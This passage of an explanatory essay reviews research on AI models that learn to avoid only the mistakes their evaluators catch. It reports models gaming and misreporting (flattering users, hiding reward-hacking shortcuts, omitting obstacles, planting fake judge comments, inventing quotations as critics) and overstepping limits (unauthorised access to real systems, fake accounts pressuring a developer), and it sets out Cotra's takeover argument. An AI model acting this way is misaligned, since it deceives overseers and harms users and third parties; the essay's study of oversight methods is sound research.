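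Attempts to clean up the training data had mixed results. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter had changed which mistakes were detectable, and the model switched to one that both the simulated user and the filter accepted.

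Adding standard safety data helped even less in the conversations about personal problems, including when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data, but it did improve the benchmark scores. One model trained this way still encouraged users' harmful impulses, although its toxicity score was 0.04, down from 0.12 before any of the training. A developer relying on the benchmark would have concluded that the model had become safer.

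The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers decided how the users would respond. They wrote the prompts that made some simulated users easy to please, and they chose settings where they expected trouble. The results show what happens when a model is trained on exploitable ratings, but not how common such ratings are among real users. Williams and colleagues argue that the 2% result makes this less important, since a small minority of exploitable users is enough to cause the problem. That is fair as long as the model can recognise those users, which was somewhat harder in some follow-up experiments with subtler clues.

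Paid raters are less exposed to this problem because the model normally has no information about the rater who will judge its answer. It can learn weaknesses that raters share, but it can't adapt to those of one person.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a related fault in a deployed model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

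The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

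A small calculation shows how an extra reward can tip the balance without anyone intending it. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, the frank answer wins by 0.25. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.)

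The account also explains why nobody stopped the release. The model did well on automatic evaluations, but none of those required for deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI also compared it with the existing version by giving it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

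That trial was not a valid test because its evidence came largely from users' approval, which was also part of the training reward. If users reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. The expert testers provided a more independent check because they judged the model's behaviour against OpenAI's published principles, but they had no figures to compare with the ratings.

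The episode looks like the active form because the model's behaviour got worse in a direction that the new reward would be expected to favour. The evidence is weaker than in an experiment, because several changes happened at once and OpenAI didn't report how the model would have behaved without the ratings. It also published no figures on how much sycophancy increased.

OpenAI monitored early use for two days and had decided by the Sunday that the model's behaviour wasn't acceptable. Someone rating a single agreeable reply has little reason to object, but people who see many replies can notice that the model agrees with everything. This suggests that some mistakes are undetectable only to an evaluator who judges one answer at a time.

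OpenAI also said that the model's memory of a user had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. This may be linked to the result in the simulations, where memory allowed the model that Williams and colleagues trained to pick out the users it could influence.

### A penalty that changed what the model wrote

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a grader that reads this reasoning can sometimes catch a shortcut that the answer alone wouldn't reveal. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google described what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well.

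The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the measurements. During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, judging by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.

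These percentages describe different things, but together they give a rough picture of the run. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there would be 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

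By this estimate, shortcuts the model didn't mention quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement even though shortcuts had become more common.

In Google's comparison run, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. So the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them when the grader could see the reasoning. The published comparison covers only what the model wrote, so it doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the increase in shortcuts. Ordinary training on a flawed reward could have caused that increase by itself.

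This is the active form, and the feature the evaluator was using is unusually clear. The intended rule would have led the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the model instead mentioned them less, which was enough to avoid the penalty. The finding comes from one small run, and the measures of shortcuts are indirect, but Google gives it as an example of why it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

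With the penalty, an attempt that takes a shortcut silently scores higher than one that takes the same shortcut and discusses it, so the model could have learned to stay silent without deciding to conceal anything.

### Obstacles that go unreported

The most recent case comes from released models, and the evidence about its cause is much weaker. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

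Suppose an agent has to compare this year's sales with last year's, but last year's file is missing. It could report the problem and deliver half the work, or it could estimate last year's figures from a chart in another document and present a finished comparison without mentioning the missing file. A manager who sees only the report will probably prefer the second one, even though they would want to know about the file. An evaluator in the manager's position would reward the omission for the same reason the evaluator in the CUDA example rewarded a silent log.

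That incentive is plausible, but OpenAI's result doesn't show that it was responsible. The company compared two released models that differ in far more than their feedback, so the result doesn't establish either the active or the passive form.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. The models can evidently notice many of the obstacles and report them when told to, so at least some of the omissions came from default behavior rather than inability.

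OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section titled "Blocker Deception". The name suggests an intention to deceive, which an omission alone can't establish. A model might not mention that a file was missing because doing so had lowered its reward in training, or because the reports it learned from rarely mentioned such problems. Running the same two tests on a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning would help distinguish these explanations.

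## What depends on the difference

Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes on a set of tasks and its evaluators catch 70 of them. After training, they catch only 21, a 70% drop. If the model has learned the intended rule, its hidden mistakes should also have fallen by about 70%, from 30 to about 9. If it has learned the passive form of the evaluator-relative rule, there are still 30.

| | Visible mistakes | Hidden mistakes | Total | Share caught |
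|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70% |
| Training cuts all mistakes by 70% | 21 | 9 | 30 | 70% |
| Training cuts only visible mistakes by 70% | 21 | 30 | 51 | 41% |

The evaluators count 21 mistakes either way, so their scores can't show which result they have got. A developer who remembers that they used to catch 70% might divide 21 by 0.7 and estimate that 30 mistakes remain. That is right if training reduced every kind of mistake, but 21 too low if it reduced only the visible ones. The share caught would reveal the difference, but calculating it requires a count of the mistakes that the evaluators missed. (The true total is higher still if accepted errors have multiplied, as they can in reinforcement learning.)

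More of the same feedback doesn't help much. Another 70% cut reduces the visible mistakes to about 6, which leaves a total of 9 under the intended rule and about 36 under the evaluator-relative rule. Further rounds can't bring the evaluator-relative total below 30, and neither can hiring more raters with the same blind spots.

In many workplaces a reviewer sends back the mistakes they catch, so the finished work contains only the ones they miss. Under the evaluator-relative rule, training reduces the corrections from 70 to 21, which saves the reviewer a lot of time, but the finished work still has 30 mistakes.

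How much all this matters depends on how much the evaluators could catch to begin with.

| Mistakes caught before training, out of 100 | Total left if training cuts all mistakes by 70% | Total left if it cuts only visible mistakes by 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 30 | 33.5 |
| 70 | 30 | 51 |
| 20 | 30 | 86 |

Research delegated to AI could easily belong near the bottom of this table. A reviewer can rerun the code behind a result but will find it much harder to tell whether the AI system left out unfavorable runs without saying so. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) suggests that a model rewarded for novel scientific findings might get the most reward by falsifying data or by p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one looks significant. If the research is about AI safety, its hidden mistakes also end up in the evidence that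 developers use to judge the next model.

A current dispute shows how hard it is to tell the two results apart. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on trials in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, which could be improved training or the newer models recognising the test. If they did recognise it, the improvement might not carry over to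 real use.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) sees the same difficulty in companies' published results on alignment benchmarks. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

### When no single mistake is a disaster

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* distinguishes low-stakes settings from high-stakes ones. In a low-stakes setting, people care only about an AI system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A chatbot that writes product descriptions is an example, because one bad description does little harm and the developer can correct the problem next month. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can do irreversible damage, for example by corrupting the training process or taking control of resources away from people.

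He also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can matter, *k* the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a given one, and *T* the total number of decisions. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the total loss should then grow no faster than

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

Because of the square root, the average loss per decision shrinks over time. If ρ is 1 and *k* is 100, and the bound holds with a constant of 1, the loss averages at most 0.1 per decision over the first million decisions and 0.01 over the first 100 million. Theorists have proved bounds like this for simple (convex) learning problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

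The bound applies only if the objective used in training is right. It covers the cost of adapting to new situations, and leaves out mistakes that the evaluator approves. Suppose that 1% of decisions are hidden mistakes costing 1 each. Their cost grows in direct proportion to the number of decisions, so it eventually overtakes the cost of adapting:

| Decisions | Most that adapting can cost | Cost of hidden mistakes |
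|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 100 million |

Low stakes limit the harm each hidden mistake does, but they don't remove the mistake. Christiano chose this setting partly because it separates the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of preventing sudden catastrophes. He also warns that a low-stakes world can go badly wrong. Even if safeguards forced every large change to happen in thousands of small steps, things could still get worse one step at a time if people couldn't understand the steps.

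It seems premature to conclude that existing techniques are good enough to call the low-stakes problem solved, as one reader of the post later did in a comment. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, every faulty program was harmless on its own, and training still produced more faulty programs that people approved.

When the stakes are high and one decision in a million is irreversible, good average performance is not enough. It also matters exactly what a model that follows the evaluator-relative rule has learned to avoid. If it avoids whatever its evaluators would object to if they knew about it, it won't disable their monitoring. If it avoids only what they will actually find out and mark down, it can satisfy the rule by disabling the monitoring. Ordinary training gives almost no evidence about which of these a model has learned, because the model seldom gets the chance to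 disable anything.

### Cotra's argument

Cotra set out the best-known argument that this could end in disaster in a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, and its *Appendices*. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a very capable model called Alex on all sorts of tasks, using human feedback and automated rewards. Magma tests Alex for unintended behaviour and trains away whatever it finds. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

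1. Alex's evaluators have biases and gaps in their knowledge, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honesty.
2. Alex understands its training and its evaluators well enough to find these opportunities. It learns to do whatever earns the most reward, which Cotra calls playing the training game. Alex might do this because it wants reward, or because a high score helps it towards some other goal.
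3. When Magma catches and penalises deception, Alex changes its strategy and keeps its motive.
4. Eventually Alex does so much important work, with so little supervision, that it can secure its reward or its other goals more reliably by taking control than by pleasing people. It takes control, and nobody can correct it any more.

There is good evidence that feedback sometimes rewards deception. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, for example, a model trained on feedback from simulated users learned to report bookings it hadn't made. Cotra describes more drastic possibilities, such as a model editing the logs that evaluators read or changing the software that records their scores. She considers these more speculative because a model may rarely get the chance and would be heavily penalized if caught.

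Later evidence supports the claim that a capable model would understand its situation. Ngo and colleagues asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 questions about a language model's own architecture and training, and it answered 85% correctly. They point out that a model with this knowledge could behave as intended most of the time and exploit the feedback only where it predicts that supervisors won't notice.

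A much simpler system can do something similar without understanding anything. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment on digital organisms, small self-copying programs that evolve by selection. The organisms evolved to detect when researchers were evaluating them, stop the unwanted behaviour, and resume it afterwards.

### Does a trained model want reward?

Many of Cotra's critics dispute that Alex would pursue reward. A model can receive reward without representing it, let alone pursuing it.

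Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment, similar to CoinRun, in which Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening boxes that each needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. Similarly, an assistant whose honest work nearly always earned good ratings might come to pursue honest work, even in the rare cases where deception would earn higher ratings.

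Cotra thinks this puts too much faith in the training method falling short. In her view, anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently misses the highest reward. She would change her mind if researchers could correctly predict many such failures in different domains. For example, they might show that a pretrained model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead.

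This holds one side to a rather high standard. Gradient descent routinely fails to reach the highest reward, as when Zhang's coding models failed to exploit tests that would have passed their incorrect programs. Brown and Young have made predictions somewhat like the ones Cotra asks for, by inferring their agents' preferences from the agents' training histories. But those were small agents choosing between coloured shapes, and predicting what a frontier model ends up valuing would take a much better theory.

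The objection is also less reassuring than it seems, because the key collector learned the wrong goal too. A model with a goal other than reward could still have a reason to look good in training, if it predicts that retraining would interfere with that goal. This would require a goal that extends beyond the current task and enough foresight to protect it. A habit of bluffing through difficult questions involves neither. The more a model's misbehaviour consists of such habits, the less it supports Cotra's conclusion, though the habits can still do plenty of ordinary damage.

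### Does better feedback change only the strategy?

Cotra considers several ways Magma could improve its feedback. In one, Alex talks to nine-year-olds while twelve-year-olds judge its honesty, then to twelve-year-olds while fifteen-year-olds judge, and so on. After enough of this, Alex might learn that somebody better informed is always watching and that honesty is the safe choice.

Cotra replies that Magma can only improve its evaluators so far. Alex could work out who the best-informed evaluators available to Magma are, and behave as if they were judging everything. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, with the era's most brilliant scholars as judges, complete honesty still wouldn't have earned the most reward.

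Cotra gives similar answers to other proposals. Using many kinds of evaluator makes Alex less certain who is judging, but Alex can look for clues, and flattery works on nearly everyone. Requiring Alex to justify its claims works well in mathematics but much less well in economics or policy, where the most persuasive argument is often wrong. Magma could also run sting operations, in which Alex seems to have a chance to hack the rating website and loses reward if it tries. Cotra accepts that stings would prevent some misconduct that Alex could have got away with, because Alex couldn't always tell a trap from a real opportunity.

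Ngo and colleagues argue that penalising misbehaviour when it is caught rewards subtler misbehaviour, and that supervisors will struggle to tell a reformed model from a subtler one. The small Gemini 4 Argon run, for example, produced a subtler model, which mentioned its shortcuts less but took no fewer of them.

But Cotra's argument also requires Alex's motive to stay fixed while training changes its tactics, and training changes the parameters that produce both. A model that loses reward every time it deceives a better-informed judge might become more careful about whom it deceives, or it might become more honest. Cotra gives reasons to fear the first, mainly that careful deception still earns slightly more reward. This assumes that training finds the behavior with the highest reward, which her critics reject, so the dispute about whether Alex's motive stays fixed is the same as the dispute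 about what training finds.

### How likely is loss of control?

Christiano accepts part of the final step. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he writes that a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well until it no longer has to, could happen too quickly for anyone to detect or correct. Retraining makes low-stakes mistakes tolerable, but here it would come too late.

He thinks parts of the overall argument are weak, though. Almost all of the reasons to expect disaster apply only to systems beyond human level, and it isn't clear how far beyond. Researchers may also find substantial improvements to RLHF. And he thinks it is a completely open empirical question how likely a model is to hide other aims by behaving well in training, even when researchers use simple countermeasures. He thinks the existing arguments make this plausible but can't justify a probability of 90% rather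 than 50%.

That seems a fair assessment of how far argument alone can go. In 2022, Cotra could think of few experiments that would settle much, because models then lacked the creativity and awareness to play the training game. Today's models have more of both. In one of the AISI runs, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, which makes the story Shah and colleagues told about bribed programmers seem less far-fetched.

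The incident is weaker evidence for Cotra's argument than it may seem. Mythos 5 was trying to complete a hacking exercise, without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, and the transcripts recorded what it did. The incident shows that a current model can try to manipulate a human reviewer to complete a task, but it doesn't show a model managing what its own evaluators see.

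### Why the difference often matters less

Many hidden mistakes eventually surface. Someone will run the faulty median function on a list of even length, and users noticed within days that the updated GPT-4o flattered them. If each hidden mistake has a 10% chance of surfacing in any month, 72% will have surfaced after a year, leaving between 8 and 9 of the 30 in the opening calculation. The developer can also train on the mistakes that surfaced, which are exactly the examples that distinguish the two rules.

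The delay can be long, however, and discovery can depend on luck. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured it. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, and the company found the fourth case, which dated from January, only in August, while assembling material to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

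Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring about incidents of this kind, which leave traces such as web addresses, but a misleading conclusion in a research summary is harder to search for. Claude may also have blind spots when reviewing its own transcripts, although it did find the known incidents.

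A manager choosing between an AI system and an employee also needs to know which leaves more mistakes after review, and people leave many. If an employee would leave 40 hidden mistakes in a set of tasks and a model would leave 30, the model is an improvement, whichever rule it follows. Societies already cope with hidden human error through second opinions, insurance and product recalls.

Those arrangements work partly because different people make different mistakes. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a second model often gives the same answer as the first. A bad habit that would affect only one accountant's clients could, in a model, affect the clients of every firm that uses it. This is a good reason to worry about scale, but it applies to any flaw in a widely used model, including flaws unrelated to how evaluators judged it.

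Someone can also be relaxed about current models and still worry about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models pretty well aligned but says he is still very worried about the future.

### What a review of current models could establish

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues in detail that the company's models won't cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It claims that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all of their behaviour. It says misalignment appearing only in some contexts could have gone unnoticed, but that the expected harm from it is low and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

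A model that had learned to avoid only detectable mistakes would probably be a case of context-dependent misalignment, since it would behave well wherever its evaluators could check. Anthropic lists as limitations that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

In October, METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected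 a higher risk.

The reason for their agreement matters more here than the agreement itself. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan without getting caught, it is safe in that respect whether it learned to avoid mistakes or only detectable ones. An argument from good behaviour in tests works only if that behaviour continues where nobody can check, and METR didn't conclude that Anthropic had shown this.

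The reviewers were themselves evaluators with a partial view, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR says that it did not change any of its own conclusions in the process. Even with this limited access, the reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

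An argument from limited capability also holds only while the capability stays limited. AI systems that can do research on AI could shorten that time, and METR has separately reviewed Anthropic's claims about this risk. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was "very low". Anthropic provided extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

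## Ways to make the intended rule win

The audits that stopped accepted errors from becoming more common all relied on exact answers or a much better set of tests, and many tasks have neither. For those tasks, a developer can still try to help the evaluator find more mistakes, tell the model how the feedback is flawed, or look for relevant knowledge in the model's internals.

### Helping the evaluator find more mistakes

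People can often confirm a mistake they would never have found on their own. A reviewer may read the faulty median function several times without thinking of even-length lists. If someone suggests the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the reviewer can see within seconds that the median is 2.5 and the function returns 3. An AI critic is a model that makes suggestions like this before the evaluator gives a verdict.

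Early results were modest. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which people inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded them. The researchers trained a critic on these known mistakes, and it got better at finding bugs of this kind. But when people used it to judge programs they weren't allowed to run, their average accuracy rose too little to rule out chance.

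The form of the help makes a surprising difference. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that checks the facts in sentences written by Gemini. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web for evidence, picks out quotations, and gives its reasoning, a verdict and a confidence level. On 1,918 sentences, the assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time and unaided people 75.1%. But people did better than the assistant on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so the researchers compared ways of helping people with those.

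The best version showed raters only the search results and quotations. It raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the assistant's own verdict was right, and did not lower it where that verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% on the sentences it had got right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters on those it had got wrong. If raters deferred to the assistant like this during training, they would pass its mistakes on to the model.

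Jain and colleagues accepted the assistant's verdicts when it was confident and gave the other sentences, with the quotations, to several people. This reached 91.3% accuracy overall. But with practice, raters' unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations stopped helping. The full display, which included the assistant's verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate.

AI judges can also benefit from a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argue for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of the five pairings of strong model and judge, adding the critic lowered the rate at which the judge approved wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points.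 The rate at which it rejected correct solutions stayed about the same. Wrong approvals usually do more damage in training than wrong rejections, so reducing them is more useful.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had stopped checking for itself. One judge worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can test both conditions before relying on a critic. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique worked as well as a longer debate. They tested only the verdicts and did not train a model on them.

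A weaker model's critiques can help a stronger model if the stronger model does the revising. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model with 3.8 billion parameters comment on answers from one with 14 billion, which then tried again. The larger model's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions. Some of the gain may come from the second try itself, because the comparison doesn't include revision without a critique. Jin and colleagues also trained a model on the improvements, keeping only critiques that led to a correct answer. That requires a way to check correctness, which developers lack on the hardest tasks.

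### Training against a critic

A critic that helps with a fixed set of answers may stop helping once the model trains against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, on competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. They used those answers only to measure the effects of training, not to compute the reward.

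A Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved the problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions. In the ordinary version, the solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the same model that solved the problems also acted as a critic, writing a short critique of each solution for the judge. If the solver's reward was *r*, the critic's was 1 − *r*. Training improved both roles at once and left the judge unchanged.

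Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that looked as if the judge had written them. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its answers. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
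|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward for correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and a reward for correct answers. The stability matters more than the small difference in peak accuracy, because a developer who has no correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks. They need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long.

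The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments, the judge was biased towards long arguments, so the critic wrote longer critiques and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it leaves less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable, but the solver used capital letters and accusations too.

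These results are encouraging for mathematics, where a false accusation is fairly easy to refute. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective tasks, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

A different approach trains the model to write answers that are easier to check. Leike describes a game in which an "honest" model is trained to solve school mathematics problems correctly, a "sneaky" one to make wrong solutions look right, and a small verifier to tell them apart. People had 45 seconds to judge each of the honest model's solutions. Their accuracy improved as this training went on, but fell when the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers. However, the model trained this way solved fewer problems than it could have. The game also requires known correct answers, at least for the training tasks.

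### Breaking a judgement into parts

A developer can ask people to judge a long answer in small pieces rather than as a whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that this helps only if people can judge the pieces more reliably than the whole.

Checking each claim in an answer can still miss what the answer leaves out. A summary of a drug trial might list three real benefits but omit a dangerous side effect, so every claim passes even though the summary is misleading. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares ways to split up the job of judging responses to questions whose answers must cover several points. On one set of such questions, the most accurate method was to split the reference answer into points and look for each one in the model's answer. This works only if a complete reference answer already exists.

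Judges can also combine the pieces badly. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tests four AI judges on claims with conflicting evidence and finds that they often choose a side when they should report the conflict. Listing the evidence for and against in a separate step corrected 88 of 193 such mistakes across the four judges. But in one comparison, it removed 17 overconfident verdicts and added 11 in which the judge reported a conflict without good reason. The judge had become more likely to report conflicts without getting much better at recognising them.

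Combining the verdicts is also difficult if the pieces share a weakness. Suppose a company's safety argument rests on four experiments, each with a 10% chance of being misleading, and fails only if all four mislead. If their errors are independent, the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of failing. If all four mislead only when a test they share is faulty, the chance is one in ten. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that an evaluator who wrongly assumes independence will be overconfident in the overall conclusion.

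People can also judge a model's criticism of an answer instead of the answer itself. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small Qwen model correctly answered 46.1% of a set of math questions from Chinese college entrance exams. People who reviewed its answers were right 53.1% of the time, and those who reviewed its critiques did only slightly better, at 56.3%.

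### Why some mistakes stay hidden

All of these methods move the boundary between detectable and hidden mistakes. Suppose an evaluator misses *H* mistakes, a critic finds a share *f* of them, and the evaluator accepts a share *a* of the critic's correct objections. The number still hidden is

$$H(1 - fa)$$

If the evaluator misses 30 mistakes, a critic finds 80% of them, and the evaluator accepts 75% of the critic's objections, then 18 are caught and 12 are still missed. Training now discourages those 18 under either the intended rule or the evaluator-relative rule. A model that follows the evaluator-relative rule still has no reason to avoid the other 12, and it may make more of them if it actively exploits what the evaluator misses.

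Debate has an advantage over a fixed set of tests because the critic improves along with the solver. If the solver knows about a flaw, a critic using the same model should usually be able to find it too. Some of the remaining mistakes would then be ones the model can't recognise in either role, and these wouldn't be evidence of which rule it has learned.

The worrying mistakes are those the critic can recognise but can't get the judge to accept. Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that these could be a serious problem. Their critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately when rewarded for doing so, but it learned only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. In the formula, *f* can therefore approach 1 while *a* stays well below it.

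### Describing the evaluator to the model

A developer may know roughly how an evaluator goes wrong without being able to catch each error. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* uses that knowledge. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator that gives the feedback. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a stricter evaluator than any in the training data. This method relies on the model to generalise to the stricter evaluator, whereas modelling the evaluator's beliefs corrects how the learning algorithm interprets feedback.

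In one experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem and a Qwen model had to say whether it was right. Each simulated evaluator had a suggestibility score *s*, between 0.5 and 1.5, which set the reward for agreeing with the user:

| User's answer | Reward if the model agrees | Reward if the model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| right | 1, or *s* if that is higher | 0 |
| wrong | *s* | 1 |

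Agreeing with a wrong answer earns more reward than correcting it when the score *s* is 1.4, but less when *s* is 0.6. If the scores are spread evenly, a model that isn't given the score earns the same average reward for false agreement as for honesty. A model that is given the score can learn to flatter suggestible evaluators and tell the truth to the others. The researchers then tested this model with a score of zero, which never appeared in training.

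After training with descriptions, the model wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% after training without them. With randomly shuffled descriptions the rate was 47.6%, so the improvement came from the descriptions' content rather than the extra text. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs with quite different outcomes. In six, the model learned to respond strongly to the description, but in the other three it kept the original model's habit of agreeing.

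This was a fairly easy test. Whenever *s* was below 1, the training reward favoured the truth, so the model directly practised being honest with a strict evaluator. Calculating the reward also required knowing whether each sum was right. On a task nobody can check, the model would have to generalise from evaluators who miss certain mistakes to one who misses none.

The second experiment required more generalisation. The researchers trained a Llama model on political writing from two progressive and two conservative editorial perspectives, with no neutral examples, and named the perspective in each prompt. When they later asked for an unbiased response, an AI grader rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training prompts didn't name the perspective.

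The untrained model scored 82.0% when given the same request and refused more often, 8.7% of the time compared with 0.5%. On even-handedness, though, the descriptions only limited the damage from the biased data. The grader came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the training texts, and the researchers treat the figures as a rough indication.

The method depends on how the model interprets the new description. If "an evaluator who never misses anything" leads it to avoid every mistake it can recognise, the two rules produce the same behaviour. If it takes the phrase to mean the strictest evaluator in its training data, the mistakes that evaluator missed remain. A developer also has to know about a flaw to describe it, and raters who all share a misconception are unlikely to mention it in the description.

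### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting uses a blunter instruction, which asks the model for the flaw itself. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on flawed examples with this request added to each prompt, then tested them without it. They reasoned that a model asked for bad behaviour can learn to follow the request without learning to behave badly by default.

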